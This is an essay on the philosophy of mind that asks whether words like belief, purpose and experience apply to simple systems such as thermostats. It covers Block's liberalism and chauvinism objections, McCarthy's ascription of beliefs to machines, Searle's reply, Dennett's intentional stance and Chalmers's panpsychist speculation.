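# Ascribing Cognition to Simple Systems: Definitions That Are Too Wide or Too Narrow

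## What goes wrong when a mental word is applied too widely or too narrowly?

People say that a dog wants its dinner, that a plant is looking for light, or that a chess program thinks several moves ahead. Each remark is an ascription, a claim that a system has a mental or cognitive property such as wanting, believing, searching or planning. Some ascriptions are figures of speech and some are plainly true, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about many in between. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. "Wants" can be defined so widely that household appliances qualify, or so narrowly that most animals do not, and a person who adopts either definition decides the hard cases without examining them.

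The thermostat is a convenient test case because its workings are well understood. UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a physics demonstration page, explains the older household type, which relies on a strip of two metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. For each degree of warming, brass lengthens by 18 or 19 parts in a million and steel by roughly 11 to 12.5, so the strip bends. Makers wind the strip into a spiral. One end connects to the dial that sets the desired temperature (the set point), and the other sits close to an electrical contact that controls the furnace.

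Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room has cooled to 19. The strip has bent far enough to touch the contact, so current flows and the furnace starts. As the room warms, the strip bends back. A short wire beneath it, called the anticipator, gives off a little heat while the furnace runs, so the strip leaves the contact slightly early, perhaps at 19.8 degrees, and the heat still arriving from the furnace brings the room to 20. The room then cools to 19 again. Electrical engineers call a device that senses a quantity and acts to bring it closer to a target a negative-feedback controller. This one is the simplest kind, which only switches on and off.

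Suppose two people disagree about whether a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. One says it does, because by "wants" she means only that it acts to bring about a certain state of affairs and does so again whenever something disturbs that state. The other says that nothing wants anything unless it reasons as humans do. They agree about how the thermostat works, and no further measurement would settle the dispute, because they disagree about what the word "wants" requires. Her definition also covers the float valve in a toilet cistern and, arguably, a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after every nudge. His excludes a baby reaching for milk. Both positions have serious defenders. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that thermostats have beliefs.

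### Liberalism and chauvinism

Her definition risks false positives, counting things as wanting when they want nothing, while his risks false negatives, excluding things that do want something. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block called these errors liberalism and chauvinism, terms philosophers of mind still use. A theory is liberal if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it withholds them from things that have them.

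A wide definition can still be informative. If "wants" applied to every feedback controller and to nothing else, someone told that a sealed box wants the room at 20 degrees would learn that the box contains some sort of sensor and some sort of switch. The word would be a misleading name for a real category. It becomes less informative as the definition widens further, and is trivialised once almost everything satisfies it. A statement that was certain to be true beforehand carries no information (in the usual measure, −log₂ 1 = 0 bits), so if rocks and rivers want things too, someone told that the box wants something learns nothing about it.

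Chauvinism, by contrast, tends to keep researchers from gathering the evidence that would correct it. If planning requires, by definition, the ability to put a plan into words, then no experiment on a rat could reveal planning, and a sensible researcher will not bother to run one.

Both charges require already knowing whether the thing has the mental property, and no one can measure wanting, for example, without some view of what wanting is. Block tests theories against cases he takes to be clear, but he also grants that many possible organisms would have no determinate mental status. The two charges are therefore most useful in extreme cases, where people on all sides accept the verdict, and much less useful in intermediate cases, which include most of the interesting systems.

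### Functionalism and Block's dilemma

Block's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that fills the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, the activity of certain nerve fibres may play this role. On this view, if something made of silicon plays the same role in a Martian, the Martian is also in pain.

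Functionalism appealed to people partly because it seemed to avoid the faults of two rival theories. Behaviourists held that to have a mental state is to be disposed to respond in certain ways to certain stimuli. Functionalists thought this too liberal, since a system might give all the right responses without the internal states that should produce them. Physicalists, in Block's sense of the word, identified each type of mental state with a type of physical state, so pain might be a particular brain state. Functionalists thought this chauvinist, since it excludes any creature that has a mind but no brain. Block accepted both criticisms but argued that functionalists could not avoid them either.

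The argument starts from the way in which a functional definition gets rid of mental words. Take a toy theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the cry "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Now put variables in place of the mental terms:

*x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow-wrinkling, and x is in F₁.*

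The definition no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry", but it still contains "skin", "ouch" and "brow". Block remarks that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that meets this definition and feels nothing. In *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia*, the philosopher Jeff Speaks (2018) gives the functionalist's natural reply, which is that the real role of pain is much more complicated. That is true, but a longer theory yields a definition of the same form. The internal states may still have any nature as long as they stand in the right relations, and only the descriptions of inputs and outputs connect the definition to the world. Which systems count as being in pain then depends on how a functionalist describes those inputs and outputs.

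A functionalist cannot describe inputs and outputs in mental terms, since a definition that counts "punching the offending person" as an output already presupposes a mind. Human bodily terms, such as light falling on the eyes or movements of the arms and legs, make the definition too narrow. Snakes have no arms or legs, and whether or not snakes have minds, one can easily imagine a snake-like creature that does, or one that communicates by emitting magnetic fields. Describing inputs and outputs as impulses in sensory and motor neurons includes the snake but excludes anything without neurons, including every possible machine. Writing a separate list for each species doesn't help either, because it would not tell us what all creatures in pain have in common, and functionalists reject the same approach when physicalists use it.

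If the functionalist instead describes inputs and outputs abstractly, as input 1, output 1 and so on, and requires only that they stand in the right causal pattern, the definition becomes far too wide. An economy has inputs and outputs, in the form of credits and debits, and many internal states. Block imagines a rich sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to share his own functional organisation. He may choose any economic magnitudes to stand for his mental states, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. On the abstract definition, the economy would then have the sheik's mental states. Block takes it as given that an economy arranged this way would not have them.

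Block doubts that any physical description could be specific enough to exclude Bolivia and general enough to include the magnetic creature. He imagines a person so badly burned that she can communicate only by changing the electrical rhythms of her brain, which others read as Morse code. Her brain has become part of her output device. Functionalists insist that no single physical description fits everything that could serve as a mind's internal states. If they are right, no single physical description fits everything that could serve as its outputs either, because the same things can do both jobs. Block presents this as an argument about the burden of proof, which seems to be as much as it can support. Much ordinary research is unaffected. A zoologist comparing two species of snake, for example, can safely describe their behaviour in terms of snake bodies. The problem arises for anyone who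 wants one definition to cover a snake, a bacterium and a computer program.

### A billion people and a machine table

A second example from the same paper became more famous than the Bolivia example. It relies on the idea of a machine table, which lists the output and next state for every combination of a device's state and input. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In state 1, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin moves the machine back to state 1. No functionalist would seriously call state 1 a desire for a dime and state 2 a desire for a nickel, but the simplest version of functionalism is the same kind of claim about a vastly longer table that describes a person.

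Block then imagines the population of China carrying out such a table for an hour. He picks China for its billion inhabitants. Each person has a two-way radio connected to an artificial body, and satellites display a symbol for the current state where everyone can see it. Each person has one trivial task, such as sending output 191 and changing the symbol to M if the symbol is G and input 17 arrives. If the table is yours, the whole system would respond to any input as you would. According to the functionalist, it therefore has your mental states, including your headache. Block finds this very hard to accept, especially for states with a felt quality, such as a headache.

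Functionalists have mostly answered that intuition is a poor guide to a case like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of their replies. One is that nobody can hold all the relevant features of such a system in mind at once, so it may seem to lack mental states because our imagination is limited. Others attribute the reaction to prejudice. Daniel Dennett suggested that we are biased against unfamiliar shapes and slow reactions, and William Lycan suggested a bias against creatures whose parts are far apart.

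Block had already conceded much of this. He wrote that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of feeling, least of all a brain. He replies that we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, but we have no such knowledge about populations. He adds that people designed the Chinese system to imitate a human being, so its design explains its screams and winces well enough without any pain. This second point is a good one against deliberate imitations, but it has no force against a strange system that nobody built to resemble us. The intuition is also less steady than its fame suggests. The encyclopedia's version explains the choice of China by the number of neurons in a human brain, whereas in Block's text each person carries out one line of a table. Block admits in a note that the intuition seems to fail if each of the little agents stands in for a neuron.

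A functionalist can try to exclude the billion people by requiring that a system share not only a matching table but also the detailed processes that scientific psychology finds in humans. Block calls this position Psychofunctionalism and objects to it with a thought experiment about Martians. We trade with them, read their novels and study their philosophy journals, and then discover that their minds use different methods throughout, relying on stored memory where ours compute, or on many rules of inference and few axioms where ours do the reverse. Block writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians think nothing and enjoy nothing. A psychology general enough for both species would solve the problem, but to develop it, psychologists would first have to decide which creatures to study, which is the question they hoped the theory would answer.

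### Experience and cognitive capacity

The choice of a headache matters in the Chinese case because a headache is an experience. Whether a system has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question from whether it has a cognitive capacity such as belief, memory or planning. Arguments about simple systems often conflate the two.

Block treats beliefs and memories very differently from feelings. He considers a version of the little agents in which they carry out every process that a true human psychology would describe. If remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like object, and one of the agents has stored such an object, there is good reason to say that the system remembers, but no comparable reason to say that it feels anything. He adds that grass could possibly look to you as fire engines look to me even though we sort, name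 and react to everything alike. But if one person believes that p is true and q false, and another believes the opposite, it is very hard to see how they could be alike in all their reactions and inferences. Beliefs therefore appear to depend on functional organisation in a way that felt qualities may not. Block tentatively supposed that felt qualities depend on the physiology or chemistry of the brain. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about a recent paper of his, he now argues for a related view about the biology that underlies the brain's computations.

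Panpsychism is a useful check on whether one is keeping questions about thought separate from questions about experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines it as the view that mentality is fundamental and ubiquitous in the natural world. The form that philosophers now take seriously concerns experience, not thought, and a panpsychist need not even hold that a rock has a mind, only that its fundamental parts have some very simple kind of experience. She could still deny that a thermostat believes or plans anything. Likewise, one can ask whether a chess program compares possible moves without taking a view on whether it feels like something to be the program. This separation is open to dispute, since some philosophers, including John Searle, argue that thoughts have an experiential character of their own. On their view, concluding that a system has beliefs would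 also mean concluding that it has experiences.

### Definitions by behaviour and definitions by structure

Even if we set experience aside, we can define a cognitive word in two ways. A behavioural definition depends only on what a system does or brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that Amelia is thirsty if, other things being equal, she would drink water when someone offered it. A structural definition requires a certain kind of process inside the system. For instance, if planning means using representations of future actions or outcomes to choose present actions, then a system that acts just like a planner but has no such representations does not plan.

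Behavioural and structural definitions classify systems differently when different processes yield the same results. One pocket calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a stored table. In the terms Block takes from Jerry Fodor, the two are weakly equivalent if they always display the same number, and strongly equivalent only if the same combination of processes leads from the keys to the display. A behavioural definition of "multiplies" fits both calculators, but a structural definition that requires working out the product fits only the first.

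Behavioural and structural definitions can each be too wide or too narrow, though there is some truth in the view that behavioural ones are liberal and structural ones chauvinist. A behavioural definition of pain includes a skilled actor who is only pretending to be in pain, and excludes a stoic who is in pain but never shows it. A structural definition that copies human psychology in detail excludes Martians whose psychology differs from ours. A structural definition that requires only an inner state that varies with temperature and makes the system act would count the bend in a thermostat's metal strip as a mental state.

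Whether a thermostat with an anticipator anticipates anything depends on the definition. The anticipator is a wire that warms up and makes the thermostat switch the furnace off before the room reaches 20 degrees, which prevents an overshoot. This counts as anticipation if the word means acting now in a way that prevents a later error, but not if something in the device must represent that error. The wire only gets warm, and it was an engineer who foresaw the overshoot. The dispute over whether trained neural networks search through options has the same form, except that nobody designed their wiring.

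## Does a thermostat have beliefs?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, the principle on which a thermostat works. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a definition of purpose that a machine could satisfy.

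### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only the inputs and outputs of the things they studied, not their internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They granted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but kept the concept because they thought that purpose in humans was a physiological fact. A person who decides to drink a glass of water chooses that goal, not which muscles contract or in what order.

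Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological", an old term for being directed to an end, for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Such behaviour depends throughout on the remaining distance from the goal. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target meets this definition. They called a snake's strike at a frog purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before the snake could correct it by sight.

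This definition of purpose is wide but still excludes many things. A roulette wheel has no purpose, since its makers design it to be random. A clock moves in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. People use guns for their own purposes but can also fire them at random, so the goal does not belong to the gun. Purposeful behaviour must also draw on energy that the object supplies. This rules out the marble in the bowl, because all the energy of its return comes from the nudge. It also means a thermostat has a purpose only if the furnace counts as part of it, since the metal strip supplies none of the heat.

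The definition also suggested a hypothesis about the brain. A light-seeking machine that overshoots its target will turn back too hard, overshoot again, and swing more widely each time until it misses altogether. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings further from side to side as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. A definition that covers both torpedoes and people can evidently still be informative if the things it groups together share a mechanism that can go wrong in the same way.

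"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ranks purposeful things by how much they predict. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. A thermostat would rank with the amoeba, and nothing in the paper implies that either has beliefs.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

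McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right.

McCarthy admitted that he chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to ascribe beliefs to machines, but he also had a detailed argument for doing so. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us to understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or to repair or improve it. He thought that ascription was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such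 as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. The thermostat is therefore a teaching example, because we can understand it without the word "belief" and so can easily see what the word adds.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He assigns one belief to each condition ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and adds a single goal, that the room should be OK. One could instead ascribe a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy doesn't think either version is clearly better, but the second is more convenient for someone who suspects the thermometer is faulty.

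According to McCarthy, the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, about the weather, or about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes anything. It need not understand the concept of "too cold", because the words and grammar of "The room is too cold" belong to our language and not to the thermostat. McCarthy also does not think that complexity is what matters. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, and perhaps also to computer hardware without its program.

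As a matter of method, McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time and refuses to combine them into a concept of mind. He says he will not try to answer the objection that a machine must also do some further thing X before we can speak of its mental qualities. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he explains that if we define "mind" to include most qualities of the human mind, we will conclude that present machines have no minds, and lose the help that our ordinary understanding of people could give us with machines.

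Even someone who has a complete listing of a program can benefit from ascribing beliefs to it. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A description in terms of beliefs may also yield general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish, and it is often close to what the designer had in mind. McCarthy gives the example of a shared computer that will not run a user's job. The computer may believe that the user does not want to run the job, that he has used up his quota, or that the job needs an unavailable resource. A person can often test these hypotheses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

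When the upstairs of his house was too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each of these three descriptions identifies a different fault with a different repair, so the mental words carry information in this case. McCarthy adds that there was no reason to say that the system knew it couldn't shut off the water, since it had no way of registering the failure.

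### McCarthy's two kinds of definition

McCarthy blamed many of the problems with mental words on poor methods of definition, and he proposed two new methods. The first is to define a concept relative to an approximate theory, which describes only some features of the world and holds only under certain conditions. A concept may have a precise meaning within such a theory and none outside it.

He illustrates this with deliberate action. An action is deliberate if it would not have happened had the agent's intentions been different, so we need to know what it means to change an intention and leave everything else alone. Suppose a theory describes some situation with three quantities x, y and z, which together fix a fourth:

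*u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5.*

If all three quantities are now 1, then within the theory, u would be 5 if x were 2. This statement has a definite truth value because the theory treats the three quantities as separately adjustable. In the real world, someone could object that changing x would also have changed y. McCarthy gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he should have bent his knees. They can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine another world in every detail.

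The sentence "If the thermostat had believed the room was too hot, it would have turned off the furnace" is plainly true in the theory that gives it three beliefs and one goal. But no single rearrangement of the metal and wiring corresponds to the thermostat's having believed otherwise. McCarthy argues that we shouldn't give up a useful concept just because it may seem to vanish when we look at it too closely.

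The second method is second-order structural definition. A first-order definition of belief would be a rule, *B(s, p)*, that tells us whether a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For one particular thermostat this is easy to write down. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one such rule for every machine. He proposed instead a test for judging candidate rules:

*β(W, M, B): the rule B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W.*

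He lists seven criteria for a good rule for ascribing beliefs. The beliefs it ascribes should include obvious consequences of one another. They should change at a reasonable pace and for suitable reasons, such as observation or inference. They should be as consistent as possible. Combined with the machine's goals, they should account for what it does. They should include anything the machine asserts, unless lying would serve one of its goals. Sometimes they should include beliefs about the machine's own beliefs or ignorance. Finally, if two rules account equally well for everything a machine does, and one ascribes only some of the beliefs that the other ascribes, we should prefer the one that ascribes fewer.

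The demand for economy keeps the theory from becoming trivial. A stone does not change or act, so we can account for everything about it without ascribing any beliefs to it. McCarthy later compared the thermostat to the number one and the stone to zero. We would not need numbers if we only counted single objects, but a theory of number would be worse if it left out such simple cases.

If several acceptable rules remain for the same machine, McCarthy says that it believes only what all the reasonably good rules agree on. He expected serious disagreement to be rare, just as a cryptogram almost never has two different solutions unless it is very short. The comparison is less reassuring for a thermostat, which has only three states to decode and so resembles an extremely short cryptogram.

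The thermostat also does rather badly on the criteria. Its beliefs come from observation, do not conflict, and lead to action that suits its goal, but it does no reasoning, and McCarthy concedes that ascribing beliefs to it has only modest intellectual benefit. A harder problem is whether it meets his condition of legitimacy. If I hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, I learn that she may close a window, put on a jumper or complain to the landlord, depending on what else she believes and wants. If I hear the same about a thermostat, I learn only that it will send one signal. Most of the information is missing, and McCarthy does not say how much has to carry over.

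### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quoted McCarthy's claim about thermostats as an example of what had gone wrong in artificial intelligence. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. In his main argument, he imagines himself in a room, following English rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. He becomes so good at this that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

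Searle's separate objection to McCarthy is that a science of the mind must be able to tell mental systems from non-mental ones. If "that hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children do, then so do the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch. The mind is then everywhere, and the theory has lost the distinction it set out to explain. Searle adds that this distinction must be intrinsic to the systems and not depend on the observer, since otherwise anyone could treat people as non-mental and hurricanes as mental.

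Much of this criticism misses what McCarthy wrote. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never claimed that all machinery, including telephones and light switches, has beliefs. The 1979 paper supports him, since it had already excluded cars and stones. It also ascribes beliefs without ascribing a mind, so it does not imply that the mind is everywhere. Someone who uses McCarthy's criteria can still study what separates a thermostat from a person, and will find many differences, including reasoning, beliefs about beliefs, language and general knowledge.

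Searle also says that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. McCarthy had declined to meet this kind of demand, and it seems too strong anyway. Few people would deny that a frog has beliefs just because none of them is superstitious. Searle does not claim to have an argument here, and openly asserts, as a fact from which the study of mind begins, that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not. McCarthy did not agree, and this case, like Block's clear cases, persuades only people who already do.

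Two parts of Searle's objection are harder to answer. He says that a belief must have content and conditions under which it is true. In his reply, McCarthy suggests telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. This explains the device well to a child, and it appears to show that the thermostat can be wrong. But the metal strip has responded correctly to its own temperature. It is wrong only about the room, which matters because people installed the thermostat to keep the room warm. Searle holds that we find it natural to describe tools in mental terms because they are extensions of our own purposes, and the candle example fits his explanation at least as well as it fits McCarthy's.

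The other part concerns the observer. McCarthy replies that belief may usefully be ascribed only to systems about which "someone's knowledge" is best expressed in that way, and that thermostats are "sometimes" such systems. This may be true of a child's knowledge of the thermostat but not of a heating engineer's. If having a belief were only a matter of usefulness, the thermostat would have beliefs for the child but not for the engineer. McCarthy can answer that he distinguished usefulness from legitimacy, and that his seven criteria refer to the machine and its world, not to anyone's needs. But he defines a "good" rule as one that agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, so his account still depends partly on the observer.

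### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), whose views McCarthy considered very close to his own, addressed this problem more directly in *True Believers*, which starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

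The third is the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if the beliefs were true. We usually assume it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a trick of the light or a lie from somebody it had good reason to trust.

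Dennett claims that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour. The strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on other mammals, birds, spiders and clams. For example, it predicts that a clam will not relax its grip until it is convinced that danger has passed. It works on chess computers too. An opponent usually has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so treating the computer as a player that wants to win rules out most of the legal moves. It even works a little on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking another.

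One objection to such a list is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern at which he is speaking as his example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that this description gives us no predictive power we did not already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. His answer serves the same purpose as McCarthy's rule of economy, under which stones have no beliefs.

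Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate an example of a believer as could hold our attention. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, though we might at first credit it with half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler. The same control mechanism, connected to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we can say at most that it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. Nothing in the device ties these letters to temperature, and only the wiring links it to this particular boiler.

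He then asks what would happen if an engineer improved the thermostat. The engineer could give it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. The engineer could also teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It could choose the fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition requires more structure inside the device and gives each of its internal states a larger role, because the device can arrive at the state in several ways and use it as a premise for further conclusions.

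Each addition also leaves fewer other jobs the device could do. The simple thermostat can control a train, but the improved one would be useless there because almost everything in it concerns rooms, weather and fuel. If someone moved it to another house, it would detect the change and adjust. Eventually only one workable interpretation of its states remains, though Dennett says that logic alone never forces us to accept it. At that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. A definition that began with behaviour therefore ends up placing severe demands on the device's internal structure.

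No single addition turns a thermostat into something that has beliefs. The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) reports Dennett's view that there is no "magic moment" at which a system becomes complex enough to be a real rational agent. He thinks that trying to separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely find it handy to treat that way would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. Still, a thermostat has so little of what we have that hardly anything depends on whether we call its states beliefs. David Chalmers later asked what it might be like to be a thermostat, but that question is about experience, not belief.

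The computer scientist John McCarthy complained that Dennett ascribed too much to the chess programs of the 1970s. Their beliefs were almost all about particular positions. They had hardly any general beliefs about chess, such as that putting pressure on a backward pawn can cramp an opponent, and McCarthy thought this explained many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished between using a law of logic and believing it, since a program might use a rule of inference without being able to represent the rule as true. An opponent who takes the intentional stance toward a program can easily overlook both limits.

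### Is usefulness a fact about the system?

The beholder problem reappears in Dennett's treatment of the lectern. He denies that the lectern has beliefs because ascribing them gives us no new predictive power. But engineers who completely understood a thermostat would gain none by ascribing beliefs to it either. Robert Nozick suggested extending this to people by imagining Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles, including the closing Dow Jones average days in advance. Ascribing beliefs to us would not improve their predictions, so if having beliefs means being usefully described as having them, we would have none from the Martians' point of view.

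Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone dial and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. Indefinitely many other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these alternatives have in common, they have missed the pattern, however well they predict each case. Dennett says we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

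Dennett illustrates the pattern with a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success will look like magic to the Martian unless he also thinks in terms of beliefs and desires.

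McCarthy had reached a similar conclusion by imagining robots built from cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules determine which cells are on or off at each step. These robots could know their world's physics and starting state exactly, which we can never do in ours. They still could not simulate their world fast enough to keep up with it, let alone predict what another robot was about to do. McCarthy claimed, while admitting that he had no idea how to prove it, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. This supports the view that such ascriptions are more than a human weakness, although strictly it shows only that any reasoner with limited resources would need them, and Nozick's Martians have no such limits.

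In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett later argued that a pattern in some data is real if it can be described more briefly than by a complete point-by-point record. This criterion gives a much better answer to the lectern example. "It stays put" is already as short as a description can be, and attributing beliefs about the centre of the civilised world to the lectern only lengthens it, whoever is looking. The criterion also suggests that one could measure how much an ascription shortens a description, which later researchers have tried to do.

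Dennett's reply refutes the claim that belief is merely in the eye of the beholder, but it does not give Searle everything he asked for. Searle wanted to know what in a system makes it a believer. Dennett answers that its behaviour has a certain pattern, which might have very different causes in different systems. He also accepts that two rival interpretations of the same person may be about equally good, and that when people deceive themselves there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that a belief is a definite state of the head, like an infection. It may be enough for many scientific purposes, but not when we want to know which process produces the pattern.

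A stricter definition would ascribe beliefs only where they unite behaviours that no single physical explanation covers. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. What they share is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A household thermostat seems to fail this requirement, because it closes its switch in only one way and the bending of one metal strip explains every occasion. McCarthy had noticed, however, that thermostats as a class measure temperature in different ways, with metal strips, gas or electronics, while the three beliefs ascribed to them stay the same. The beliefs therefore provide some unity, but "negative-feedback controller" describes the class just as well without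 suggesting that a thermostat might change its mind.

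## Can a theory of mind avoid finding minds everywhere?

McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats but declined to ascribe minds to them. Someone who proposes a general theory of which physical systems have minds cannot decide case by case like this. She has to accept whatever the theory implies about thermostats, rocks and DVD players, or change the theory. If it implies that one of them thinks or feels, critics tend to treat this as a refutation, though supporters sometimes accept it as a discovery.

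### Experience in a thermostat

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers speculates that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential, so that any physical system that carries information has some corresponding experience. He then asks what it is like to be a thermostat. His thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or neither, so its experience could take only three forms. Chalmers suggests imagining a visual field that is all black, all white or all grey, but says even this is much too rich, because a blank visual field still has a layout in space.

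Chalmers did not think we should dismiss the idea that a thermostat might have experiences. He argued that if we go down the scale from people to dogs, mice, fish and slugs, and then to very simple networks of neurons, there is no obvious point at which experience vanishes. To the objection that we know everything inside a thermostat and have found no experience there, he replied that a complete account of a brain's neurons would not mention experience either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), an essay defending a kind of panpsychism, similarly argues that if you described everything your brain is doing to a stranger without using words such as "vision" and "feeling", he would very likely conclude that the machine you described was not conscious.

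The argument from the scale is weaker than it looks, because a gradual decline can still end at zero. If someone removes water from a glass one molecule at a time, she cannot name the moment when the liquid is gone, but a single molecule is not liquid. Panpsychists reply that experience differs from liquidity. Physicists can explain from the properties of water molecules why many of them together flow, but nobody knows how to explain from the properties of neurons why many of them together should feel anything. The same essay quotes the philosopher William Seager's summary of the case for panpsychism, which is that if we rule out strong emergence (the appearance of a property that even complete knowledge of the parts would not explain), nothing can go from non-conscious to conscious, so consciousness must be a fundamental feature of nature. Accepting this argument depends on thinking that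 the missing explanation is impossible, not just unknown.

Chalmers was undecided about panpsychism, and he distinguished thermostats from rocks. A rock does not process information as a unit, so he preferred to say that it might contain systems that have experiences, without the rock itself having any.

That distinction leads to the main difficulty for panpsychists, which William James described in 1890 and philosophers now call the combination problem. If twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody there is aware of the whole sentence, however hard they think and however closely they stand together. Similarly, if each particle in a brain has some minute experience, we still need to know why the brain also has a single large experience and a rock does not. Panpsychists made experience fundamental to avoid an unexplained jump from matter to mind, but they must now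 explain how many small minds form a large one. If they say that a special law of nature joins the small minds together, they have accepted something very like the strong emergence they wanted to avoid. This objection seems much more serious than the complaint that conscious thermostats are absurd, because it doesn't depend on intuitions about thermostats.

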